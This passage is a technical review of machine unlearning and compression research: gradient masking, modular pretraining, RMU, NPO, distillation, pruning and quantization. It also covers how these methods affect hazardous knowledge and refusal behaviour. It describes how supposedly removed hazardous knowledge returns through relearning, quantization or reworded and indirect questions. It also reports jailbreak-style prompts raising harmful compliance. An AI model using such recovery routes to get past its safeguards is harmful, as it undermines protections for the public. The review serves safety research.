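This is still inconclusive. Deletion removed 1.7% of the parameters, and the general parameters did not learn from the ordinary grammar and vocabulary in the biology articles. Both could hide a small benefit from freed capacity. The model also trained on only about 20 tokens per parameter, so it probably had spare capacity already.

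### Two versions from one training run

Localization also provides a version of the model that still has the hazardous knowledge, which filtering can't. A developer could give the complete model to vetted vaccine researchers and release the reduced version to everyone else. With the standard settings, however, Selective Gradient Masking produced a complete model that was bad at biology, with a compute penalty of 85%.

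The reserved parameters may have been too few to hold the subject, or the rules may have kept them from making good use of the rest of the model. Shilov and colleagues changed both at once, reserving four times as many hidden units and letting biology text change the embeddings and some other shared parameters. The penalty on biology fell to 30% before deletion but was still 88% afterwards. The result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the additional capacity.

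*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method designed to confine hazardous knowledge by giving a model a large shared part and a small removable module for each sensitive subject. One model with 800 million parameters had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Each module added about 49 million parameters. Half of the training batches on a sensitive subject updated the shared part as well as the subject's module, so that the module could build on the shared part.

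With complete labels, this model performed about as well as five separate filtered models, each trained for a different combination of subjects, which together took five times as much compute to train. When half of the data had no labels, the modular method did better than filtering. Removing a subject's module left the model predicting that subject about as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for filtering. The researchers credit absorption but acknowledge that they haven't tested this explanation directly.

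They also trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, which covers most of the range of small models. Both filtering and their method removed the knowledge more completely in larger models. They suspect that a very small model improves on virology papers mostly by learning general language, which it can learn from any text. If so, its loss on such papers is a poor measure of its knowledge of viruses.

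The larger models had only one training run each, and nobody has tested how well the separation persists after a developer trains the model to follow instructions. In a post about *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, the researchers call the work preliminary and say that Anthropic, which collaborated on it, has not used the method in its production models.

### Moving knowledge within a finished model

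All these methods require training a model from scratch. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead try to gather knowledge already spread throughout a finished model. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, in which a router chooses the blocks, or experts, that process each token.

The researchers first find the experts that hazardous text uses more than ordinary text does:

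score = frequency of use on hazardous text − frequency of use on ordinary text

In each layer, the method copies the eight highest-scoring experts and weakens the originals. During training, hazardous text updates only the copies, while ordinary text updates only the original experts and can't use the copies. Two extra loss terms train the router to send hazardous text to the copies. After training, the copies are deleted and RMU is applied to remove the hazardous knowledge that remains.

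The three models tested include Qwen3.5, with 35 billion parameters, and Gemma 4, with 26 billion, both well above the usual limit for a small model. The table gives scores on WMDP-Bio, where guessing scores 25%. Fine-tuning means training on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions with no life-science material.

| Treatment | Qwen3.5 (%) | Intern-S2 (%) | Gemma 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
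| Copies deleted | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| Same RMU cleanup, no copies made | 41.6 | 33.3 | 48.5 |
| Copies deleted, then RMU | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| Copies deleted, then RMU, then fine-tuning | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| Copies deleted, then RMU, copies restored for fine-tuning, then deleted again | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |

Deleting the copies left most of the hazardous knowledge in place, and RMU removed much of what remained. Moving existing knowledge is harder than directing new knowledge to the right place from the start. When Jin and colleagues used only the masking rule from Selective Gradient Masking on Intern-S2, the model still scored 68.4% after deletion, because the rule controls where new knowledge goes but doesn't erase what the original experts already hold. The copies did contain a lot of hazardous knowledge, however, since returning them to the cleaned-up Qwen3.5 raised its score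 from 32.4% to 80.8%.

The method also removed useful knowledge. Intern-S2 scored 68.2% on general exam questions in biology and health, compared with 85.8% after RMU cleanup alone. In other subjects, the difference was about one point.

The best results after fine-tuning depend on keeping the copies in the model during that stage, so that they absorb hazardous knowledge that would otherwise return to the other experts. The original developer can do this, but someone who downloads the public version doesn't have the copies. Fine-tuning without them, which is closer to that person's situation, brought Qwen3.5 back to 63.0%, even though the training text contained no life science. Deliberate retraining on virology papers would be a harder test.

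## Removing knowledge after training

REX uses RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) for its final cleanup. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced RMU, along with the test questions that O'Brien and colleagues later used to measure hazardous biology knowledge. The benchmark, whose name stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, also has questions on cybersecurity.

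### How RMU works

RMU changes parameters in a few neighbouring layers. The representations these layers produce, which are the lists of numbers they pass on for each token, become useless for texts in the forget set and stay the same for texts in the retain set. The loss, as given in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), has a part for each set:

loss = average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over forget tokens + α × average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over retain tokens

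Here h(t) is the representation of token t in the model being modified, and h₀(t) is its representation in the original model. The vector u is a random direction, chosen once at the start, and c sets how far the target lies along it. The weight α determines how much preserving the retain set matters.

Suppose a representation has only two numbers and the target c·u is (6, 8). The original model represents "virus" in a virology paper as (3, 1). The squared distance to the target is 3² + 7² = 58, so training moves the representation towards (6, 8). If "river" in a harmless article drifts from (2, 4) to (2.1, 3.9), the second part of the loss is 0.02 × α, and training moves it back towards (2, 4). By the end of training, all the words of the virology paper have nearly the same representation, so the later layers can't distinguish them.

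The value of c has to suit the model, because a target too close to the original representations barely changes them. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes an adaptive version that sets the target's distance in proportion to the size of the original representation.

### Results on models with 7 billion parameters

Xu and colleagues report that RMU lowered the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, a chat model, on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions while largely preserving its MMLU score. They add that the second part of the loss protects only what the retain set covers. If the retain set contains no immunology, nothing in the loss discourages damage to the model's knowledge of immunology.

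RMU was less reliable on other material. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang, 2026) tested it on 7-billion-parameter models trained on BBC news articles or Harry Potter books. The table compares the results with those of a model trained only on the retain set. All scores are out of 100.

| Test | Before unlearning | After RMU | Trained on retain set alone |
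|---|---|---|---|
| News: reciting the forget set | 57.3 | 27.2 | 20.3 |
| News: questions about the forget set | 66.5 | 47.8 | 32.6 |
| News: questions about the retain set | 54.9 | 42.0 | 55.3 |
| Books: reciting the forget set | 99.7 | 11.1 | 14.5 |
| Books: questions about the forget set | 47.1 | 22.4 | 30.3 |
| Books: questions about the retain set | 69.1 | 60.8 | 68.7 |

On the news articles, RMU left much of the knowledge in place and lowered the model's score by 13 points on material it should have kept. On the books, the model answered questions about the forget set worse than a model that had never trained on it, so RMU did more than undo the training. RMU had almost no effect on the model's knowledge of the invented authors in TOFU. The overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones fell only from 0.98 to 0.92, whereas a model trained without the forget set scored 0.40.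 Di Gennaro and colleagues used the recommended settings for each method where they could, but better settings for these datasets may exist.

Most alternatives to RMU act on the model's output. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by raising the loss on the forget set. Since the loss has no upper limit, the method has no natural stopping point, and the damage spreads beyond the forget set. On both the news and the books, it reduced the scores on both the forget set and the retain set to zero.

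NPO, which the database experiments above used for comparison, weakens each step as forgetting progresses. If r is the probability the model now gives to the forgotten answer, divided by the probability it gave originally, then at the simplest setting the weight of the next step is proportional to

r / (1 + r)

Negative preference optimization (NPO) weakens its updates as the model forgets an answer, scaling them by a factor that starts at 1/2 and falls to about 1/100 once the answer has become a hundred times less likely. Even so, NPO alone destroyed all the knowledge the model was meant to keep in both tests. Adding a loss term that kept the model's outputs on the retain set close to those of the original model preserved most of that knowledge, but the score for questions about the news it was meant to forget fell only from 66.5 to 51.8.

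Di Gennaro and colleagues' own method, MASC, compares each token of an answer to be forgotten with the few alternatives to which the model gives the highest probability. It lowers the correct token's probability only where that token is still clearly more likely than the alternatives. Training stops automatically once this is no longer true of enough tokens. On TOFU, training took 88 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with 305 to 983 seconds for the other methods.

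The check also limits how likely the model is to reproduce the answer word for word. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens, and at 11 of them the correct token has a probability of at most 70%. The probability of producing the whole answer is then at most 0.7¹¹, or about 2%. However, the model may still state the same fact in other words.

### Why the knowledge comes back

RMU changes only a few layers, so the knowledge stored in the others remains. Retraining probably only has to repair the disturbed representations for the later layers to use that knowledge again. This would explain why, in Shilov and colleagues' relearning test, a model treated with RMU needed a seventh as much text as one trained with gradient masking.

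Other unlearning methods have the same problem as RMU. Di Gennaro and colleagues cite several studies in which a little further training or simple processing, even quantization, recovered knowledge that a model had supposedly unlearned. Xu and colleagues therefore distinguish removal from behavioural suppression, which blocks an output but may leave the underlying knowledge recoverable. Either could produce a low WMDP score right after unlearning. Developers can't tell which occurred by inspecting the parameters, because nobody can read from them what RMU has changed, a limitation that *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) also mentions.

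### Copying an unlearned model

If the hidden knowledge is in the parameters, a developer can try to copy the model's behaviour without copying its parameters. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues suppress the unwanted knowledge in a teacher model, then train a student model to imitate the teacher's outputs.

Suppose the student starts with random parameters. Training gives both models the same text and adjusts the student until its probabilities match the teacher's. After "The capital of Australia is", the teacher gives "Canberra" a high probability, so the student learns the fact. But suppose the developer has trained the teacher to spread its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens when it is in the middle of a hazardous laboratory method. Each token then gets 0.002%, and the student learns to match these probabilities, which don't indicate which token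 is correct. The teacher's parameters may still contain the method, but the student never receives those parameters.

Fine-tuning the original model to produce the same outputs is less robust because training starts from parameters that contain the knowledge. A small change that blocks the knowledge may lower the loss enough that training no longer pushes the model to erase it.

Training a new student takes much more compute than fine-tuning, so Lee and colleagues also developed UNDO, a version that takes less. UNDO partly damages the unlearned model by adding noise to all its parameters, then repairs it by training it to imitate the undamaged version. More noise destroys more of both the hidden knowledge and the useful knowledge, so the repair takes longer. With very little noise, the method resembles ordinary fine-tuning, while with enough noise the student starts almost from scratch. A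 developer can therefore adjust the noise to choose how much compute to use for robustness.

Lee and colleagues compared UNDO with other methods for making unlearning robust. One looks for parameter settings where small changes hardly affect the outputs, and another adds noise to the representations of forgotten material. UNDO resisted relearning better at every strength the researchers tried. The comparison also included UNDIAL, which trains a model on altered versions of its own outputs but doesn't damage the parameters first. UNDO's advantage over UNDIAL suggests that imitation alone is not enough for robust unlearning and that the starting parameters matter, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

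### What this means for distilled models

Developers often make small models by distilling larger ones, and Lee and colleagues point out that unlearning adds little computation if distillation is already planned. The developer of the hypothetical phone assistant could suppress virology in a large model and then distil that model into a student with a billion parameters, which would need no separate unlearning.

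This protection depends on how the developer distills the student. If the student starts as a cut-down copy of the teacher instead of from random parameters, it may inherit some of the hidden knowledge directly. If it also trains on ordinary web text, it can learn hazardous material from any passage the developer failed to remove. The teacher can also pass on a fact through its outputs if it no longer answers a direct question but still reveals the answer when asked in another form.

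Distillation also makes it harder to tell why a student lacks a harmless fact. Unlearning may have damaged the teacher, the student may be too small, or the distillation text may rarely have mentioned the fact. To check whether unlearning is responsible, the developer could distil a second student of the same size, on the same text, from the teacher as it was before unlearning. If a fact is missing from the first student but present in the second, unlearning probably caused the loss.

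### Forgetting too little and too much

Whether a teacher model has forgotten a fact depends on how it is tested. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses the term under-forgetting when a supposedly forgotten fact reappears after the question is asked differently. Over-forgetting is the loss of other facts the model should have kept.

One of their examples is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff in January 1986. A developer might want a model to forget the disaster but not the shuttle. The table lists the kinds of questions they use, slightly reworded.

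| Question | Kind | Should the model still answer? |
|---|---|---|
| How many seconds after liftoff did Challenger break apart? | Direct | No |
| How long had Challenger been flying when it broke up? | Paraphrase | No |
| Which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff? | Reverse | No |
| How many seconds into the flight did the January 1986 disaster happen? | Indirect | No |
| In what year did Challenger first fly? | Neighbouring fact | Yes |
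| How deep is the Challenger Deep? | Shared word | Yes |
| How many seconds did Usain Bolt take to run 100 metres? | Shared form | Yes |

A model has under-forgotten if it refuses the direct question but answers "73 seconds" to the paraphrase, and over-forgotten if it can no longer give 1983 as the year Challenger first flew. A test using only the direct question and a general exam would miss both failures.

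Peleg and colleagues turned these ideas into a dataset called SUITE. It covers four topics, with 25 facts to forget in each, and every question has 15 variants. Different language models wrote the variants for training and for testing, so that a method can't succeed just by adapting to one style. The indirect questions appear only in the test.

A fact counts as forgotten only if the model doesn't reveal it in answer to any variant of the questions about it. This is a strict standard. With three kinds of question and 15 variants of each, a model with an independent 2% chance of revealing a fact each time would fail on 60% of the facts.

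### Better questions for unlearning

Peleg and colleagues applied several methods to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a Meta model with about 3 billion parameters. They trained it once on SUITE and once on a simpler dataset, which had only direct questions about the disaster and a more limited retain set. The table shows how many facts about the disaster the model still revealed in at least one variant, and its average score on everything it should have kept.

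| Method | Facts revealed, simpler data (%) | Facts revealed, SUITE (%) | Retained score, simpler data (%) | Retained score, SUITE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 100 | 100 | 51.1 | 51.1 |
| RMU | 100 | 100 | 46.9 | 49.8 |
| NPO | 96 | 12 | 40.8 | 39.8 |
| GradDiff | 16 | 4 | 23.8 | 45.2 |
| JensUn++ | 4 | 0 | 47.1 | 50.5 |

GradDiff combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. With the simpler data, the model forgot most of the disaster but lost more than half of its score on retained knowledge. With SUITE, it forgot more and kept far more of that score. Comparing two unlearning methods can therefore mislead if each method uses different data.

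RMU was the exception. After training on the simpler data, the model revealed only 4% of the facts in response to direct questions, but adding indirect questions raised the figure to 80%, and reverse questions brought out every fact. Some correct answers to reverse questions could be guesses, since there were only a few space shuttles, but guessing can't explain the indirect results. Training on SUITE instead of the simpler data barely helped.

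RMU also seemed to respond to a word more than to a subject. It disrupted the model whenever "Challenger" was capitalized, even in a question about the letters in the word, but not when it was lowercase. If the same happened with the name of a virus, RMU could block a harmless question about a vaccine and miss a hazardous question that described the virus without naming it.

Several methods also made the model give unusable answers. When Peleg and colleagues had Llama unlearn all four topics in turn, an earlier method called JensUn cut the share of facts the model revealed from 95% to 14%, but 77% of its answers about the forgotten topics were gibberish. Other methods led the model to make false and damaging claims about a real person. Peleg and colleagues developed JensUn++, which trains the model to give a proper refusal instead, even after the first few words of the forgotten answer. With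 this method, the model revealed 3% of the facts and produced no gibberish.

A polite refusal is better for users than an invented accusation, but we would also expect one from a model that still has the knowledge. The researchers retrained the models on retained questions, and the unlearning from JensUn++ survived best. This retraining resembles a harmless update, and retraining on the forgotten facts themselves would be a harder test.

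### Losses close to the forgotten subject

Even JensUn++ lost the most on facts closest to the forgotten topic. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Machine Unlearning Under Retain-Forget Entanglement* by dividing the retain set into material closely related to the forget set and everything else. They call the link between forgotten and retained material "entanglement", and it makes the related material easy to damage.

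One experiment used an existing method called DELETE to make an image classifier forget aquarium fish, one of 100 kinds of object that it sorts into 20 broad groups. Accuracy on aquarium fish fell from 90% to 0.7%. Accuracy on the four other kinds in the "fish" group also fell, from 80% to 3%, while accuracy on the 95 unrelated kinds fell only from 85% to 82%.

Average accuracy would hide this. With equal numbers of test pictures of each kind, it falls from about 85% to 79% across all 99 retained kinds. A developer who checked only that figure could release a model that no longer recognizes fish. Similarly, a medical assistant could keep a good average score after unlearning virology and be useless on vaccines.

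Cheng and colleagues also tested RoBERTa-base, a small language model, as a classifier of offensive comments. They first trained it on wrong labels to treat offensive comments about LGBTQ people as normal, then tried to remove this error. One existing method reduced accuracy on harmless comments about the same people from 95% to 58%, while accuracy on other comments fell by less than 5 points. Unlearning that targets unsafe behaviour can thus make a model worse at handling harmless text about the same group.

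Their own method has two stages. The first raises the loss on the forget set while keeping the loss on unrelated material constant, and ignores related material. The second restores the model's performance on the related material, using training steps chosen so that they hardly change the other two losses.

Keeping the average loss on the forget set constant in the second stage doesn't ensure that every picture stays forgotten. Suppose two forgotten pictures each have a loss of 5. If training changes the losses to 0.1 and 9.9, the average is still 5, but the model now recognizes the first picture. Cheng and colleagues therefore add a penalty for changes in how the losses are distributed. With this penalty, accuracy was 2% on aquarium fish, 78% on the other fish and 81% on unrelated pictures, so most of DELETE's damage to the other fish was avoidable.

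### A proof that forgetting costs something

Cheng and colleagues' results leave open whether a better method could remove knowledge without reducing the model's performance elsewhere. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* that, under certain assumptions, no method can do this for knowledge learned in pretraining. If a model learned something only through later fine-tuning, the developer can remove it by restoring the earlier parameters. The model then performs as it did before fine-tuning, but it also loses anything useful that the fine-tuning taught.

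For pretrained knowledge, let γ be the amount by which the score on the forgotten subject must fall, and let d be the distance that unlearning moves the parameters. The proof requires three assumptions about models close to the original.

- Moving the parameters by a distance d changes the score on the forgotten subject by at most K × d. The parameters therefore have to move by at least γ/K.
- The original model is already close to its best on retained knowledge, so moving in the most favourable direction improves that score by at most about ε₀ × d.
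- Every move, in any direction, also carries a penalty on retained knowledge of at least (μ/2) × d².

The loss of retained knowledge is then at least (μ/2) × d² − ε₀ × d. Putting in the smallest possible distance gives

retention cost ≥ μγ² / (2K²) − ε₀γ / K

which is positive as long as ε₀ is less than μγ/(2K). For example, with γ = 2, K = 4, μ = 0.8 and ε₀ = 0.1, the parameters must move by at least 0.5, and the cost is at least 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05.

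The result depends heavily on the third assumption, which Chew and colleagues call strong. It comes close to assuming that all knowledge is entangled. A model with billions of parameters may well have directions in which its parameters can change without affecting the retained knowledge that matters, and the proof would not apply to such a model. The formula also can't be used to estimate the size of the effect in practice until someone measures its constants.

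Experiments by Chew and colleagues support the distinction between pretrained and fine-tuned knowledge. They tested unlearning of real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits in two models that process both images and text, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. With NPO, scores on invented people and landmarks, which the models had learned through fine-tuning, dropped sharply in the first pass over the data. Scores on real ones fell much more slowly. Tests on invented facts, such as TOFU, may therefore make unlearning look easier than it is.

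The image tests showed another form of under-forgetting. After RMU, Qwen's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about pictures of the subjects it was meant to forget fell from 89% to 2%. When the question named the subject in text, accuracy fell only from 86% to 84%. RMU had stopped the model from connecting a subject's appearance to its name, but had removed almost none of the facts about it. The researchers had applied unlearning to both image and text inputs in their benchmark, so a developer of a phone assistant with a camera would have to test both.

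### Do small models pay more?

If small models use each parameter for more purposes than large ones do, removing one subject should damage others more. The chance collisions that Huang and colleagues found in a small model fit this prediction. But unlearning can damage retained knowledge for several other reasons, and few experiments vary only model size.

Di Gennaro and colleagues fine-tuned four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, on TOFU's data about invented authors. They then used MASC and SimNPO to unlearn 10% of that data. SimNPO is a variant of NPO that doesn't use the original model as a reference.

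Before unlearning, larger models had memorized more. On the fitted curves, going from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters roughly doubled how closely a model reproduced the original answers, but improved its answers to paraphrased questions by only about a third. After unlearning, the difference between sizes had largely disappeared. Overlap with the forgotten answers was about 0.4 at every size, close to the 0.40 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model never trained on the forget set.

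The score for retained knowledge, however, rose with size. The fitted curves run from about 0.40 at half a billion parameters to 0.60 at 7 billion for MASC, and from 0.42 to 0.62 for SimNPO. Small models therefore have less useful knowledge left after unlearning, but this doesn't show that they lost more. Di Gennaro and colleagues don't report the score for each size before unlearning, and larger models usually score higher even then. If the smallest model had fallen from 0.45 to 0.40 and the largest from 0.70 to 0.60, the largest would have lost more.

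Their experiment also used knowledge added by fine-tuning, which Chew and colleagues found easier to remove. Facts about invented authors are largely unrelated to the model's other knowledge, so the results are weak evidence about a subject like virology, where removal is most likely to damage related knowledge.

Peleg and colleagues tested unlearning on real facts and reported scores before and after. When models unlearned four topics one after another with JensUn++, the score on the most closely related facts fell by 5.3 points for Llama and 9.4 for Ministral, both with 3 billion parameters. The smallest drop among the three models tested was 2.7 points, which must belong to Qwen3.5-9B. This fits the idea that smaller models lose more related knowledge, but the two 3-billion-parameter models differ from each other by more than Llama differs from Qwen. The model families also had different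 training data and knew different amounts about the topics beforehand.

The choice of method made a larger difference. On the same Llama model, the average score on all retained questions fell by 1.6 points with JensUn++ and by 9.9 with NPO. Training settings also matter. When Chew and colleagues compared RMU with another method on LLaVA, RMU was clearly better at one learning rate but clearly worse at a rate five times higher. If a study uses one learning rate for models of every size, a difference caused by an unsuitable rate could therefore look like an effect of size.

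Cheng and colleagues did not vary model size in their experiments, and the constants in Chew and colleagues' proof could rise or fall with size. If small models store knowledge more densely, the penalty μ might be larger for them, but nobody has measured it.

A fair comparison would use models of several sizes from one family, all trained on the same text, and remove the same subject learned in pretraining from each. Researchers would tune the removal method separately for each size and stop when all the models had forgotten the subject equally, judged by paraphrased and indirect questions. They would then compare how much each model had lost on closely related facts, relative to its own score before removal. Training the small model longer on the retain set would show whether it still had room for the facts it lost.

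## What pruning and quantization remove

A developer can also make a small model by pruning or quantizing a larger trained model. Neither method uses a forget set, so what the model loses depends on which parameters pruning deletes or how quantization rounds them.

### Rounding and deleting weights

Most of a layer's parameters are weights, numbers by which it multiplies its inputs before adding up the results. The simplest kind of quantization rounds every weight to the nearest of a few evenly spaced values. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, give the spacing for N bits as

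spacing = largest absolute weight / 2^(N−1)

Suppose a layer has four weights and the largest has an absolute value of 0.80. The spacing between quantized values is 0.80/128 = 0.00625 at 8 bits and 0.80/8 = 0.1 at 4 bits.

| Version | First weight | Second weight | Third weight | Fourth weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.80 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Rounded to 8 bits | −0.80 | 0.3125 | 0.06875 | 0.01875 |
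| Rounded to 4 bits | −0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Smallest half pruned | −0.80 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows magnitude pruning, which deletes the weights closest to zero. A small weight can still matter if its input is large. A weight of 0.02 whose input is usually 20 adds 0.4 to the result, while a weight of 0.31 whose input is 1 adds only 0.31. Newer pruning tools, such as SparseGPT and Wanda, therefore run a small sample of text through the model and are designed to change each layer's output on that sample as little as possible. If the sample contains no medical text, weights that the model needs only for medical questions will probably look unimportant.

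### Stored facts and facts in the prompt

In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) found that pruning damages a model's memory for facts sooner than its ability to use facts in the prompt. They tested four models with 13 to 33 billion parameters, using SparseGPT to remove more and more weights without retraining. They looked for the highest level of pruning that kept average accuracy within 5% of the original (at least 57% for a model that started at 60%).

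| Task | Weights that could go (%) |
|---|---|
| Answer trivia questions from memory | 30–40 |
| Answer questions with a relevant passage in the prompt | 50–60 |
| Give a made-up answer stated in the prompt instead of the true one | 70 |
| Work out a rule for classifying numbers from 32 examples | 60–70 |

The third task is the clearest test of reading, because a model that relied on its memory would get it wrong. The difference also appeared without pruning, among OPT models, which Meta had trained separately at several sizes on the same amount of text. Going from 30 to 13 billion parameters lowered recall by more than 5%, but on questions with a supporting passage, a model with 6.7 billion parameters stayed within 5% of the largest.

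Jin and colleagues suggest that every independent fact needs its own share of the parameters, while one small set of parameters can handle many kinds of prompt. They didn't test this explanation, though it fits the bit-counting experiments. A pruned model may also fail to recall a fact because pruning damaged the connections it used to find it, rather than because it ran out of space. Nobody retrained these models to see what they would recover.

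Newer work on much smaller models shows that the pruning method also matters. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed whole layers from four models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. The pruned models kept at most 7% of their original score on school mathematics and at most 5% on function calling, which means choosing the right software function and filling in its inputs. Function calling depends heavily on information in the prompt, so the pattern that Jin and colleagues found doesn't hold for every task of this kind. Removing two of Llama-3.2-1B's 16 layers eliminated its function-calling ability, mostly because it no longer wrote calls that a computer could read.

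Averaged over six abilities, the pruned Llama model kept about 35% of its original scores, and brief retraining on roughly a million tokens raised this to 83%. The retrained model still had two fewer layers than the original, so a shortage of parameters can't explain most of the initial loss. However, the retraining examples resembled the tests and used answers written by the unpruned model, so recovery may be weaker on other tasks. A developer whose pruned model has lost a skill should try retraining before concluding that the model is too small for it.

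### Does pruning erase memorized text?

Pruning also makes models less likely to recite their training text. In *Pruning as a Defense*, Gupta, Waghela and colleagues (2025) gave Pythia models the openings of training passages and counted how often the models continued them word for word. Deleting the smallest weights across the whole model reduced the share of passages recited from 0.65% to 0.12% in a 160-million-parameter model and from 2.2% to 1.4% in a 12-billion-parameter one. Recitation fell proportionally more in the smaller model, even though the researchers removed only 10–15% of its weights, compared with 35–45% of the larger model's. But the smaller model's result rests on few passages, since 0.65% of the 5,000 tested is only about 33.

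Pruning also worsened perplexity, which is 2 to the power of the loss in bits. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens. In the 12-billion-parameter model, pruning all layers raised perplexity from 7.42 to 8.20. Pruning only the attention layers reduced recitation further, to 0.8%, but raised perplexity to 10.79.

Gupta and colleagues didn't compare their pruned models with randomly pruned ones, so their results can't show whether pruning specifically removes memorized text or just makes the model worse at everything. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, made this comparison for attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer. They trained an on-off switch for each head, penalizing every head left on while trying to keep the loss on Wikipedia text from rising.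 They then removed the switched-off heads, between 37% and 61% of the total, and compared the result with removing the same number at random. The table gives the number of passages recited after a 32-token opening.

| Model | Heads removed | Passages recited | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion) | None | 5,540 | 10.08 |
| | Selected | 473 | 9.16 |
| | Random | 330 | 146.82 |
| Pythia (2.8 billion) | None | 20,000 | 7.56 |
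| | Selected | 2,875 | 7.32 |
| | Random | 4,326 | 18.30 |
| Pythia (6.9 billion) | None | 20,000 | 6.90 |
| | Selected | 3,500 | 6.73 |
| | Random | 4,751 | 17.20 |

Removing that many heads stops most recitation, whichever heads they are. Choosing the heads carefully mainly preserves the model's ability to predict ordinary text. This benefit may be narrow, because the researchers measured perplexity on new text from the same source they had used to select the heads. They did not test whether the models still knew the facts in the passages.

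Exact recitation is also easy to disrupt. If a slightly damaged model has a 95% chance of getting each token right, it will reproduce 32 tokens in a row only about 19% of the time (0.95³²), though it may still give the same information in other words. Pruning is therefore more useful for stopping a model from copying a novel than for stopping it from explaining a dangerous method, where the exact wording doesn't matter. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro warn that longer prompts or a different sampling method might still recover the original text.

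### Removing flat directions

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) found a more selective way to suppress recitation. They deleted directions, which are patterns of change across many weights, instead of single weights. Curvature measures how sharply the loss bends as the weights move along a direction. If many different texts depend on a direction, its average curvature is high. A direction that matters for only one memorized passage may have high curvature for that passage, but its average over a large sample of text is close to zero.

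One experiment used a large text sample to estimate the curvature of the loss along directions in the MLP layers of Ai2's OLMo-2 model with 7 billion parameters, then removed the flattest directions from three late layers. The model was given 64 tokens from each of a set of passages it had memorized and tested on the next 48. The share of passages it recited exactly fell from 99.9% to 3.4%, while perplexity on other text rose from 19.04 to 22.84, or by about 0.26 bits per token. In a model with 1 billion parameters, exact recitation fell from 98.5% to 2.8%, with a similar rise in perplexity.

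The method also reduced recitation of memorized text that the researchers had not targeted. Afterward, the 7-billion-parameter model recited 16% of a set of historical quotations, compared with 60% after an earlier method that learns from a list of passages to remove. A simpler edit that removes the weakest directions in a layer's weights, without measuring curvature, did about as well. The model then recited 17.5% of the quotations and had slightly lower perplexity.

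The edit affected some abilities much more than others. The table gives the range of scores on several tests of each ability, as a percentage of the original model's score.

| Ability | Score kept (%) |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106 |
| Answering questions with the source in the prompt | 93–99 |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86 |
| Mathematics | 66–74 |

In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same correct steps as the original model but added 20 + 80 + 160 and got 220 instead of 260. Arithmetic may rely on memorized sums or on mechanisms for precise calculation that few other tasks use, and the experiments can't show which.

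Accuracy fell most on the rarest kinds of facts. It dropped by 78% on the chief executives of companies but hardly changed on common kinds, such as a country's largest city. Small models also leave out rare facts during training, but here the facts were already in the model, and the edit removed directions that the model needed for few texts. The edit would be a poor way to remove virology from a medical assistant, because a rare drug warning could disappear along with a rare laboratory method. Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have erased the memorized text, and they expect that some of it could return after further training.

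### Safety behaviour after compression

In *Decoding Compressed Trust*, the first broad study of safety after compression, Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024) found that quantization preserved safety better than pruning. They compressed three 13-billion-parameter models and tested them for stereotypes, fairness, toxicity, privacy, ethics and resistance to misleading inputs. According to the project page, 8-bit versions lost less than 3 points on every measure. A 4-bit version of Llama 2 Chat lost less than 5 points and improved on fairness and ethics, but one 3-bit version lost over 50 points on its worst measure. Pruning half the weights lowered scores by more than 5 points on at least three measures.

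A good score on ordinary tasks didn't guarantee good behaviour. One 3-bit method preserved the model's score on the MMLU exam but increased risks on several other measures. Refusals also complicated the comparison, because a model that declines more questions about stereotypes can look less biased even if its associations haven't changed.

There is less evidence on truthfulness. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, 4-bit rounding changed four models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, by between −2.4 and +0.2 points. All four models had already undergone unlearning, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary models.

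Newer measurements of refusal conflict on whether 4-bit models refuse less. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) helps explain why. It compared three chat models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their quantized copies on the same harmful requests. In one test, the software wrote the first few words of a compliant reply and the model continued it. The original Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content 18.0% of the time, and a 4-bit copy 24.2%. But in the other test, which used prompts designed to get around refusals, the original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% and its 4-bit copy with 34.8%.

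The 4-bit Llama copy also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it hadn't become better at recognizing harmful ones. The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change in either test.

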